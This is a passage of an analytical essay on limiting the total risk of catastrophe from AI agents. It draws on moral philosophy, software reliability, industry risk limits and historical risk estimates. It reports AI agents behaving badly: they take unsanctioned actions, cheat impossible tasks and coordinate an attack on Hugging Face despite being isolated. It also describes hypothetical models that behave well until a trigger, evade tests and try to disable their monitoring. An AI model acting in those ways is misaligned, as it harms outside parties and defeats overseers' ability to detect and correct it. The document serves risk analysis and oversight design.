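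These objections are much weaker when the harm is a single shared catastrophe. A court system that wrongly convicts ten people in a million is far better than one that wrongly convicts a thousand, yet the probability of at least one wrongful conviction is close to 100 percent in both. That probability is a poor measure of how well courts perform, but it is the right measure for a catastrophe, because the first occurrence counts as failure. If a million cautious actions would together almost certainly cause a catastrophe, the rule ought to forbid the policy of taking them.

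Huemer's question about whose risks count is also easier to answer for AI agents. A blackout harms its victims just as much whichever agent caused it, so the total should include every action that could cause one. The juries seem unfair because a defendant's freedom depends on what the jurors did in earlier trials. Nobody suffers a comparable injustice if one software agent has less freedom to act than another because of earlier risks.

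An operator must also count past risks that caused no harm, as a running risk budget does. Otherwise the agent could reset its budget after every harmless step and keep taking risks forever. The harder problem is that no single operator controls every source of risk. If ten companies each keep their risk just within δ, the probability that at least one of them causes the catastrophe can be almost 10δ. The industry's total risk can therefore be unacceptable even when each company's risk is acceptable by its own standard.

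### Limiting the risk to each person

In 2008, the Journal of Philosophy published two replies to Jackson and Smith in the same issue, Hawley's *Moral Absolutism Defended* and a paper by Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch. According to Tarsney, both defend versions of the threshold view. Anyone defending such a view has to decide what the threshold applies to.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch argue that we can avoid the paradox by basing the prohibition on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier could object to a high risk of dying unjustly, but the actual risk is 9 percent, and shooting the other skier does not increase it. The marksman may therefore shoot both. The same reasoning would allow criminal trials to continue even though courts are almost certain to punish some innocent people every year, because the risk to any given person is small.

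Huemer answers with a case he calls War Options. Joe is a soldier in a just war who can end it in three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it would take. The limit on the risk to any innocent person is 10 percent.

| Tactic | Innocent people killed | Highest risk to any one person | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother | One, with probability 10.1% | 10.1% | Forbidden |
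| Bomb a building with 500 people inside | 500, with probability 10% | 10% | Allowed |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random | One million, for certain | 10% | Allowed |

If Joe's only options were to shoot the brother or destroy a randomly chosen city, the rule would require him to kill a million innocent people to avoid a 10.1 percent chance of killing one. Choosing the city at random allows this because it spreads the risk over ten million people and keeps each person's risk within the limit.

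No such lottery is possible with a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because each person's risk is the same as the total risk. But the original paradox comes back. Huemer notes that a limit on individual risk fails to resolve it when two acts endanger the same person. He grants that such cases are less common, but any two acts that risk a shared catastrophe endanger the same people.

The limit therefore has to cover each person's total risk from all the actions. For a catastrophe that kills everyone, this is the same as a joint constraint, and the argument of Aboodi, Borer and Enoch gives a moral reason for it, since everyone can object to the total. But if the catastrophe would destroy only one city, an operator could still meet the limit on each person's risk by choosing at random which city to endanger. A separate limit on the probability that at least one city is destroyed would prevent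 this.

### Judging each choice on its own

Critics of threshold rules also ask where the number t comes from. Tarsney derives it from *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket dominates because both have a 50 percent chance of paying at least $1, but only the tails ticket can pay $2.

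In Tarsney's main example, you have a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. The game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise counts as infinitely good and breaking one as infinitely bad. If the probability that you promised is 50 percent, the chances of reaching each level of value are:

| Value of at least | Painting | Game |
|---|---|---|
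| 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| +∞ | 50% | 0% |

Painting dominates, so you should help your friend. If the probability of a promise falls to 49 percent, the game has a 51 percent chance of being worth at least 20, while painting has only a 49 percent chance. Neither option then dominates, so you may go to the game. The threshold in this simple case is 50 percent, but it can fall to 40 percent if you are unsure how much you would enjoy the game.

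Tarsney recognises that these thresholds are too lenient for serious wrongs, since a judge should not accept a 49 percent chance of punishing an innocent person. He presents dominance as a minimum requirement and allows stricter ones, so an operator cannot get a useful value for δ from dominance alone.

Tarsney answers the paradox by applying the threshold only to simple choices. If the marksman may shoot each skier, he may shoot both, even with one bullet, because there are still two choices to make. But if the only possible shot would hit both skiers, there is just one choice, and it is over the threshold. Whether the marksman may hit both with one bullet therefore depends on whether he could have shot them separately. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive. In the grid example, his view would let the agent upgrade every substation with one command, provided it could also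 have upgraded them one by one.

Tarsney accepts this drawback because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He starts from the claim that one person may take a 1 percent risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. If so, a thousand people may each do the same with different victims, although the chance that at least one innocent person dies is then about 99.996 percent. And if a thousand people may do it, one person may do it a thousand times. Denying this last step implies that someone can lose a permission by using up a lifetime "moral risk budget", which Tarsney finds implausible. A few more steps lead to the conclusion that one may kill ten innocent people for certain to save 10,000, which no absolutist can accept. Tarsney thinks the least bad option is to reject the step from many separate choices to a single choice with the same effects.

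The argument depends on the victims being different people. Suppose instead that a million agents each take an independent one-in-a-million risk of the same catastrophe. One of these risks might be acceptable, but together they would more likely than not cause the catastrophe. Tarsney sees no reasonable way to deny the step from one agent to many, but it is easy to deny in this case. A risk budget also no longer looks arbitrary, because each new risk adds to the probability of the same event.

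### Giving up absolute priority

Huemer's solution is to drop the idea that any moral reason has infinite weight. If a violation that is certain to occur has a finite weight W, then a probability p of that violation has weight p × W, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

This removes the incentive to split tasks. Suppose the grid upgrade is worth 1,000 points and the blackout would be a loss of 100 million. As a single command, the upgrade has an expected loss of 5,000 points, so the agent should not run it. If the agent divides the work into 100 steps, each is worth 10 points and has an expected loss of 50, so the agent should not take any of them. If the blackout were a loss of only 10 million points, the upgrade would be worth doing either way. The method works equally well for separate wrongs and for one shared catastrophe.

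It sets no upper limit on risk, a disadvantage that Ono and colleagues also found in penalties. If the upgrade were worth 10,000 points, the agent would go ahead even with the larger loss of points for a blackout.

Lee-Stronach describes two ways to keep the priority of avoiding wrongs without a fixed threshold. One is to rank options by how well they avoid wrongdoing and use benefits only to break ties. This gives the same answer however one divides the acts, but the slightest extra risk outweighs any benefit. Barrington observes that a driver who reasoned this way would stay at home until he starved, because every trip slightly raises the chance of killing someone.

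The other way is to put a ceiling on the total value of benefits. In Barrington's illustration, killing someone has a value of −10 million and ordinary benefits can never add up to more than 1,000, so no benefit can justify a risk above one in 10,000. Huemer's proposal sets no such limit. But if the ceiling applied to each action separately, an agent could split a task into 100 parts and count benefits of up to 1,000 for each, or 100,000 in total. To prevent this, the ceiling has to cover the whole horizon, as δ does.

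## Whether the risk belongs to the action or to the system's disposition

A limit on the whole horizon does not determine how fast the total risk grows. The compounding formula treats every action as a separate chance of catastrophe, which suits accidents such as a misread file or a garbled command. But some dangers exist before the system acts. For example, training may leave a model willing to sabotage its operator. That willingness is a *disposition*, a lasting property of a trained system that determines how it and all its copies behave across many situations.

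### Two systems with the same first-action risk

Suppose two AI systems each have a one-in-a-billion risk of causing a catastrophe with their first action. One is prone to independent accidents, so every later action carries the same risk. The other has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having a dangerous disposition. If it has the disposition, each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the catastrophe, and if it doesn't, no action ever will. Multiplying the two chances gives one in a billion for its first action.

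| Number of actions | Total risk, independent accidents | Total risk, possible dangerous disposition |
|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 10^6 | 0.1% | 0.063% |
| 10^7 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10^9 | 63% | 0.1% |

Over the first thousand actions the two totals are almost identical. Over a billion actions, they differ by a factor of more than 600.

To derive the disposition column, let q be the probability that the system has the dangerous disposition, and let p be the per-action risk if it does. With probability 1 − q the system is harmless and never causes the catastrophe. With probability q it is dangerous, and it then gets through n actions without a catastrophe with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

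> P(at least one catastrophe in n actions) = q(1 − (1 − p)^n)

While np is far below 1, the total risk is about qnp and grows in proportion to the number of actions, as it does for accidents. Once np is well above 1, the total risk levels off at q. Neither more actions nor more copies can raise it above q, because either all the copies have the disposition or none does.

As with the hidden fault, the union bound greatly overstates the total here. Over a billion actions it gives 100 percent instead of 0.1.

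### What people can learn from clean behaviour

If an operator knows that accidents happen at a rate of one in a billion, a clean record changes nothing, and the next action is as risky as the first. (If the operator doesn't know the rate, a clean record can put an upper bound on it.)

A clean record is more informative about a disposition, because a dangerous system is less likely to produce one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is dangerous after m clean actions is:

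> q(1 − p)^m / (1 − q + q(1 − p)^m)

The numerator is the probability that the system is dangerous and has still behaved well. The denominator is the total probability of a clean record, whether or not the system is dangerous. In the example, the probability of a dangerous disposition falls from 0.1 percent to 0.037 percent after a million clean actions, and to about one in 22 million after ten million. But if the operator collects this evidence in real use, they have already taken nearly all of the original 0.1 percent risk by the ten millionth action.

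This reasoning assumes that a dangerous system would have had chances to reveal itself. Suppose instead that the disposition has no effect until some trigger occurs, such as the model gaining control of the servers it runs on. Until then, a dangerous model behaves exactly like a harmless one. This means p is zero for every action before the trigger, so (1 − p)^m equals 1 and the probability of a dangerous disposition stays at q, or 0.1 percent, even after a billion clean actions.

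In practice nobody knows what the trigger would be, or whether there is one. Suppose half of the 0.1 percent belongs to a disposition that acts from the start and half to one that needs a trigger. A hundred million clean actions before the trigger all but rule out the first disposition, so the total falls to 0.05 percent, and more clean actions before the trigger barely lower it further. Tests are especially weak evidence if the model can tell them from real use, since real use may itself be the trigger.

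### Software that may have no faults

Reliability engineers have long faced a similar choice. *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes two extreme positions on critical software. People who hold the "statistical" position require inference from realistic testing or operation, while "perfectionists" require convincing signs that the software is free of defects. A statistical claim gives the probability of failure per demand. A demand is an occasion when the software has to work, such as a flight or a reactor emergency. A perfectionist claim can also give a probability, that of the software containing no fault that could ever cause the failure in question.

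Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that the probability of fault-freeness explains how aircraft certification really works. Certifiers mostly examine requirements, code and the links between them. Such checks can uncover faults, but they don't measure how often the software would fail. More checking therefore supports more confidence that there are no faults. If f is the probability that the software is fault-free, and p is its probability of failure per demand if it isn't, then:

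> P(no failure in n demands) = f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^n

This is the mixture formula again, written for survival instead of failure, with f in place of 1 − q. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but f does not change. Software without faults does not fail however often it is used, so the probability of surviving any amount of use is at least f.

*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) compares two ways to be 90 percent sure that a system will never fail in 10,000 demands. Engineers could show that its probability of failure is at most one in 100,000 per demand, or that there is a 90 percent probability that it has no faults. For a billion demands, the probability of failure per demand would have to be about one in ten billion, while a 90 percent probability of no faults would still be enough.

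A claim that software is fault-free also carries over more easily to new uses. A failure rate depends on how often each kind of demand comes up, so it changes when the users change. Fault-free software stays fault-free as long as the range of possible demands and the correct responses stay the same. This would be a great advantage for an AI system whose users and attackers constantly invent new requests, but the range of possible demands on such a system is also hard to define.

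Engineers still have to account for possible faults. All the aircraft of one type may make between 10^8 and 10^9 flights, while the tests before certification may include only about a thousand. Rushby and colleagues suggest that certifiers need enough evidence to cover only the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they support a prediction for the next period, when the fleet is larger. A company that releases an AI model to a few customers before releasing it to millions could use the same reasoning, but only for dangers that would show up early. If a model becomes dangerous only after some trigger, six months without a failure before the trigger do not support a prediction for the six months after it.

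Strigini and Povyakalo calculate the minimum probability that software with a clean record will keep running without failure, when nobody knows how often it would fail if it had faults. A high failure rate would already have caused a failure, and a very low one would do little harm, so the worst case is a rate in between. Suppose engineers start with 50 percent confidence that a safety system in a car has no faults, and the fleet then drives for a year without a failure. Even in the worst case, the probability of another clean year with the same fleet is above 80 percent. Over longer future periods, this minimum falls towards the original 50 percent.

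A single failure reduces the probability that a product is free of faults to zero. The engineers then have to withdraw and repair the product, or show that the failure had another cause. Waiting for a catastrophe would be too late, so an operator of AI systems has to look for lesser misbehaviour that indicates the same disposition. For example, if one copy of a model tries to disable its monitoring and fails, the operator has reason to suspect every other copy.

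Probably no one could credibly claim that a large AI model is free of faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) discusses Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main system runs on about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it was free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so such a claim might have been possible for it. A language model has billions of learned parameters and no complete specification, so the claim would be far less plausible for it than for the Sizewell software. A small program that checks an agent's requests for permission might be simple enough to support such a claim.

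Littlewood and Rushby show how to combine a complex main system with a simple backup. If the main system fails on a given demand with probability 1 in 1,000, and there is a 1 percent chance that the backup has a fault, the probability that both fail on that demand is at most the product, 1 in 100,000. This bound uses the pessimistic assumption that a faulty backup fails whenever the main system does.

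Multiplying the probabilities is safe here because whether the backup has a fault doesn't depend on which demand comes up. It would not be safe for two complex programs, because experiments have shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult demands. Over n independent demands, the same multiplication gives a total risk of both failing of at most 0.01 × (1 − 0.999^n), another case of the mixture formula, so the risk never exceeds 1 percent, however long the plant runs.

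Both systems can still share a defect. If the safety requirements leave out some danger, for example, neither system will guard against it. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability c for such defects and assume that a shared defect makes failure certain. Applied to the mixture formula, this gives:

> P(at least one catastrophe in n actions) ≤ c + (1 − c) × q(1 − (1 − p)^n)

The bound can't fall below c, however small q and p become. British assessors commonly refuse to accept that any system's failure probability is below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby suggest one in 100,000 for c. If a regulator set c at that value for AI, no operator could show that its total risk was below one in 100,000.

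### Risk per second, or the chance of ever becoming dangerous

People easily confuse the two kinds of risk. For example, *The role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty in quantifying*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, withdraws an earlier claim that if running an imaginary AI system for one month has a 5 percent chance of destroying the world, then running it for five years has a chance of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent.

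The author now thinks that this holds only if the 5 percent is entirely *aleatory*, meaning that it comes from chance in the world, like a fair coin toss. It could also be *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from our ignorance of how the world works. For example, there might be a 95 percent chance that the system is completely safe and a 5 percent chance that it destroys the world on its first day. Then five years carry no more risk than one day, and anyone alive on the second day knows they were lucky. The author adds that good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety in advanced AI because of "treacherous turns", in which a system behaves well until it can win a conflict with people.

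Commenters replied that whether risk compounds depends on whether each month, or each question, brings a separate chance of failure, not on whether the uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic. If chance determined a system's values once, when someone first switched it on, the risk would be purely aleatory but would not compound. Conversely, a well-meaning system might fail on 1 percent of possible questions, scattered in a way that nobody understands. Each new question would then bring a new risk, even though the uncertainty comes from ignorance.

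A 5 percent risk stays at 5 percent over five years if it is settled at the start, but grows to about 95 percent if it recurs every month. Someone who thinks these two cases equally likely should put the five-year risk at about 50 percent.

The author and a commenter then disagreed about what to estimate. The author gave considerable weight to systems that are harmless at first but have a roughly constant chance per second of becoming dangerous. Such a system might break out of its confinement, reach a critical insight or develop an internal process with goals of its own. The commenter recommended estimating the probability that the system becomes dangerous during its planned operation, because people have much better intuitions about that than about a risk per second.

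The author gave three reasons for continuing to measure the risk per second. Many systems might become dangerous eventually, but not on any reasonable timescale. People may want to run a potentially dangerous system for a limited time. And if most of the risk lies far in the future, people can use the time before then to prepare.

The commenter is right that intuition is a poor guide to risk per second. Ten years contain about 3 × 10^8 seconds, so a constant risk of 10^-10 per second adds up to about 3 percent, and a risk of 10^-9 to about 27 percent, yet hardly anyone can tell which rate is closer to the truth. But an operator can't use a single figure for the whole period to decide whether to run the system for a week or for ten years. It would be better to ask experts for the total risk over several periods. If an expert puts the risk at 1 percent for the first year and 2 percent for the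 first ten, the expert must believe that the danger is concentrated early, and the operator can ask why.

### Failures that come together

Recent incidents show that failures of AI agents are far from independent. *Incident Report* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity test in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, all in 10 of the 122 runs. If the 19 actions had been spread randomly across the runs, about 18 runs would have contained at least one.

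One model took 17 of the actions, although it made only 43 of the runs. We would expect this if the models differed in disposition. But the same model stayed within its instructions in 34 of its 43 runs, so a disposition can set how likely a kind of behaviour is without determining what each copy does.

Some of the runs also shared a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible by the permitted route, and some agents reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left behind. These causes can make failures cluster even among models with different dispositions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so the numbers don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

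*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another made contact, and about 700 of them joined a single attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on their shared message board joined. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found the board were often ones with impossible tasks that had gone looking for a way to cheat, so the high rate doesn't mean that most copies of the model would attack a company if left alone.

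The number of failures here is about 700 if each harmful agent is counted separately, or one if the whole attack is counted as a single failure. Clustering can make a chance constraint easier to satisfy, because the same average number of harmful actions then falls into fewer episodes.

But clustering can make an episode much worse. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached. An estimate of p based on agents working alone would not account for this. Clustering also weakens safeguards that rely on redundant checks. Suppose ten model copies each check a dangerous request, and each has a 1 percent chance of approving it. The probability that all ten approve it is 10^-20 if their errors are independent, but could be as high as 1 percent if they share a blind spot.

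METR wants companies to investigate what "motives" drove the agents in serious incidents and how training and deployment conditions produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The answers would help an operator decide whether to count an incident as one bad run or as evidence against every copy of the model.

### Tasks, deployments and model versions

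Risk can also belong to something between the single action and the trained system, such as a task or a deployment. An impossible task may lead an agent to break rules at every step, so the risk belongs to the task, and splitting the work into more steps adds little risk. When a hospital gives an agent too many permissions, the risk belongs to that deployment and affects every task the agent does there. Training a new version of the model brings a new chance of a dangerous disposition.

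If each new version has a 0.1 percent chance of a dangerous disposition that would cause a catastrophe, independently of the others, the total risk over ten versions is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1 percent. A company that released a new version every week would reach about 41 percent in ten years. The risk compounds over versions instead of actions. If the versions share training data, so that either all ten inherit the same flaw or none does, the total stays at 0.1 percent.

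The table shows an invented example of a company's risks over five years.

| What brings a new chance of catastrophe | Number of times | Risk each time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model version | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| A new deployment | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% |
| A new task | 10 million | 1 in 100 billion | 0.01% |
| A new action | 10 billion | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.01% |

By the union bound, the company's total risk is at most 1.12 percent. Halving the number of actions would lower this bound by only 0.005 percentage points, while releasing one fewer version would lower it by 0.1.

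What counts as a new version isn't always obvious. Strigini and Povyakalo treat repaired software as a new product that needs a new estimate, since a repair can introduce faults. By the same logic, further training creates a new version of an AI model, even if the company keeps the old name. The value of q may be much lower for a small update to a well-tested model than for a model trained from scratch. If an agent keeps learning while it works, its disposition may change from day to day, and a bound that assumes a fixed disposition no longer applies.

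The record of earlier versions could help in estimating q for the next one. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* studies how to use the operating experience of similar past systems for this purpose. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that the new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters, and that nobody can be certain the old ones were free of faults, since a fault may not have shown up yet. They suggest treating the old products as "quasi-fault-free", with a failure probability very close to, but not exactly, zero. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, apply a similar idea, "quasi-perfect" software, to pairs like the one at Sizewell.

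A past safety record is even weaker evidence for AI models, because a new version is often more capable than its predecessors and has access to more tools. If a dangerous disposition appears only in models capable of acting on it successfully, a long series of weaker versions without incidents provides little evidence about the next one.

### When an operator needs both limits

A limit per action suits dangers that arise anew each time, such as an attacker's text in a file that the agent opens, while a limit per version suits dangers that training creates. An operator who faces both needs both limits. If a is the risk of an accident per action, n is the number of actions, and q is the probability that the version has a dangerous disposition, the total risk is at most na + q by the union bound. To keep it within 0.2 percent over a billion actions, the operator could require q to be at most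 0.1 percent and a to be at most one in a trillion. Checking each action carefully can't make up for a q of 5 percent if the model will run long enough for a dangerous disposition to take effect.

A limit on q alone is not enough either. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine aircraft software with a 90 percent chance of having no faults that could cause a catastrophe, but a 1 percent risk of catastrophe on every flight if it has them. They expect the public would reject this software and want evidence that even faulty software would rarely fail.

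The second limit is also useful when an operator can't show that a dangerous disposition is unlikely. Suppose the best estimate of q is 10 percent, δ is 0.1 percent and the agent will take a million actions. As long as np is small, the total risk is about qnp, so p has to be at most one in 100 million even if the model is dangerous. The operator would need outside controls to achieve this, such as isolated computers and human approval of irreversible steps. The estimate of p must assume that the model is looking for ways around those controls, because a figure based on months of good behaviour could be far too low.

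## How much total risk is tolerable

Every calculation so far has used a given total risk limit δ. Choosing that limit is as much an ethical decision as a technical one, and regulators of aircraft, reactors and rockets have set such limits for decades. Their figures differ enormously, partly because the regulators count different events over different periods.

### Limits in other industries

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews the limits that other industries use, then discusses how AI companies should set theirs. The table combines some of its examples with the main benchmark for US reactors and the strictest level of IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems.

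| Event | Limit | Counted per | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe damage to a US reactor's core | 10^-4 | Reactor-year | Regulator's benchmark |
| Death of a member of the public from a UK nuclear plant | Unacceptable above 10^-4, broadly acceptable below 10^-6 | Plant-year | Regulator's targets |
| Failure that prevents an aircraft's continued safe flight and landing | 10^-9 | Flight hour, for each kind of failure | Guidance for meeting a US design rule |
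| Dangerous failure of a continuously working safety function, IEC 61508 level 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | Hour | Design target |
| Casualties among the public from a US rocket launch | 10^-4 expected casualties | Launch | Rule |

None of these is an observed rate. At 10^-4 per reactor-year, a world fleet of 400 reactors would suffer about one damaged core every 25 years. The actual record is somewhat worse, at about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. Five commercial reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. A limit per reactor also does not cap the industry's total risk, which grows with every reactor built.

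The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each possible catastrophic failure, so the limit for the whole aircraft is looser, at 10^-7 per hour. When regulators derived these limits, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally among them.

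IEC 61508 sets four levels of reliability for a single protective function, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. For a function that rarely has to act, level 1 allows a 1 to 10 percent probability of failure each time it is needed, and level 4 allows 0.001 to 0.01 percent. Engineers pick the level after estimating how much danger the rest of the plant leaves, so the standard alone doesn't determine the risk of an accident.

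The tolerable limit also depends on which accidents it covers. US launch rules once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Koessler and colleagues report that a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined later replaced them, so the total stayed about the same. An operator of AI systems who sets δ for one route to catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, needs a smaller value than one who sets δ for all routes combined.

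Many regulators also set stricter limits on accidents that would kill more people. The Dutch nuclear limit is 10^-5 a year for an accident that kills ten people, 10^-7 for one that kills 100 and 10^-9 for one that kills 1,000. Each tenfold rise in deaths lowers the permitted probability a hundredfold. A tenfold reduction would be enough to keep the expected number of deaths the same, so the steeper rule puts extra weight on avoiding large accidents.

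Regulators don't agree on how strict to be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 10^-6, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 10^-11, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

Extending the Dutch formula to the death of all eight billion people gives a limit of about 10^-23 a year, though the Dutch regulator never intended the formula for extinction. A limit that fell only in proportion to deaths would be about 10^-14 a year. The choice of how steeply the limit falls as deaths rise hardly matters for small accidents, but for extinction it changes the limit by nine orders of magnitude.

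### Compton's three in a million

During the Manhattan Project, physicists considered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation about this with Arthur Compton, who had led the project's Metallurgical Laboratory. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". She wrote that calculations put the chance slightly lower and the project continued. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the threshold as one in three million, about a ninth of the figure in Buck's text.

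No known calculation produced such a number. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found neither a probability nor any result from which to derive one in the Los Alamos report on the question. The report gives a physical argument that the reaction would lose energy faster than it gained it. When a professor of radiation physics repeated the figure in 1975, Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, replied that ignition was impossible and not a matter of probabilities. In 2000 Bethe suggested to Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head".

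Kent notes that Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account, and infers that Compton probably did give the figure. It may record the risk one senior scientist thought he could accept in a world war, but it is worthless as an estimate of the danger. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

### Kent's critique of the collider studies

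Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, was writing about a later scare. In 1999 some people worried that the RHIC, a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Two groups of physicists used astronomical evidence to bound the risk. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, and stars don't turn into strange matter at any noticeable rate. One group derived bounds on the probability of catastrophe between 10^-5 and 2 × 10^-11 over the collider's ten years, depending on the assumptions. The other group's main bound was 2 × 10^-8, which it called safe and stringent.

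Kent multiplied that bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The weakest bound gives 60,000. He doubted that anyone would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. By the usual principles of risk analysis, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number. He accepted that the true risk might well be zero, since the data gave only an upper bound. But he argued that people whose only reassurance is the bound should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were that high. The same test applies to an AI developer who offers an upper bound as evidence of safety.

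The second group also claimed that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and with a bound of 2 × 10^-8 on the risk of each run, the bounds add up to 1. If the runs are independent, this allows a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth over that period.

Kent proposed three stricter limits, and in each case he wanted the risk to be well below the figure:

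| Reasoning | Limit |
|---|---|
| Fewer than one expected death | 1.6 × 10^-10 for the whole experiment |
| Consistency with British radiation policy | 10^-15 per year |
| The same, counting future lives | 10^-22 per year |

The radiation policy for nuclear waste stores required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it was below 10^-6 a year. Kent assumed that a typical accident would kill about five people and scaled the limit down in proportion to the world's population.

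The policy's figure describes the risk to an exposed individual. If the yearly risk of extinction were 10^-6, each person's yearly risk of dying from it would also be 10^-6, which meets the policy's limit. The limit falls to 10^-15 only if it matters how many people share the danger. Anyone who quotes 10^-6 as the accepted standard for extinction implicitly assumes that the number of people doesn't matter. Huemer's example of a soldier is a good reason to think it does, because if only individual risk counted, the soldier could permissibly destroy a city as long as he picked it at random.

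Kent granted that a limit of 10^-15 might be too strict once benefits are counted, because basic physics may have a small chance of leading to a discovery that saves many lives, and that chance could easily exceed 10^-15. He recommended more firmly that society agree on a limit before anyone proposes the experiment, and that experts with no stake in it take part in the debate. The physicists consulted at Brookhaven had in effect applied their own standards.

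### What the AI proposals would decide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he says he would accept a powerful AI that completed a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He calls a task pivotal if it stops others from building an AI that would kill everyone. He chose this threshold to show how little he asks of alignment research, which he thinks still can't meet it. Someone who thinks extinction is otherwise almost certain can accept a 50 percent risk as an improvement, but the threshold is no guide for a company that could wait.

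Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes that developers get permission to release a system only if they first prove that the risk of losing control of it is low enough. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, quotes him as asking for a yearly risk of one in a hundred million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements", but that is 10,000 times stricter than the US benchmark for core damage. Koch reports a better comparison in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, where Russell sets the acceptable risk of a meltdown at one in a million a year and compares one in a hundred million to the risk of extinction by asteroid. Kent gives about the same figure for an asteroid ten kilometres across.

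Russell adds that some chief executives put the risk of extinction from AI near one in ten, which would exceed his limit by a factor of ten million. That factor assumes the one in ten is also a yearly risk. If it covers a decade, the factor is about a million. The gap is so large in both cases that the choice of period doesn't matter much.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first state how much risk would be too much and then use that figure to set its capability thresholds. They do not propose a figure themselves. When deciding whether to start a large training run or release a model, the company would rely mostly on the thresholds, because estimates of the risk itself are still unreliable. For example, a company that tolerated a 0.01 percent increase in the chance that terrorists acquire a biological weapon would have to judge how good a model's laboratory advice could become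 before the increase exceeded that limit.

Stating the limit early makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors to counter this. They would prefer regulators to set the limit, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

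### Benefits forgone

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, compared growth with extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In the simplest version of his model, society uses advanced AI for T years and then stops. Consumption grows by 10 percent a year in that time, and each year carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Set today's consumption at 1 and the value of being extinct at 0. Jones takes a year of life to be worth about six times a year's consumption. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, the expected well-being after T years is:

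> e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

The first factor is the probability of survival and the second is the well-being of the survivors. The product is greatest when 6 + 0.1T = 10, so the best choice is T = 40. Consumption is then 55 times as high as today, and the probability of extinction along the way is 33 percent.

The result depends heavily on the logarithm, which keeps rising however rich people become. If well-being is instead 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption, it still equals 6 today but can never exceed 7. The best choice is then to stop after about four and a half years, with a 4 percent risk of extinction. Even infinite consumption would not justify a one-time risk above 14 percent, because people already have 6/7 of the maximum possible well-being. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which examines how much existential risk a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster growth, also finds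 that the benefits of AI can outweigh the loss from extinction only if well-being has no upper limit.

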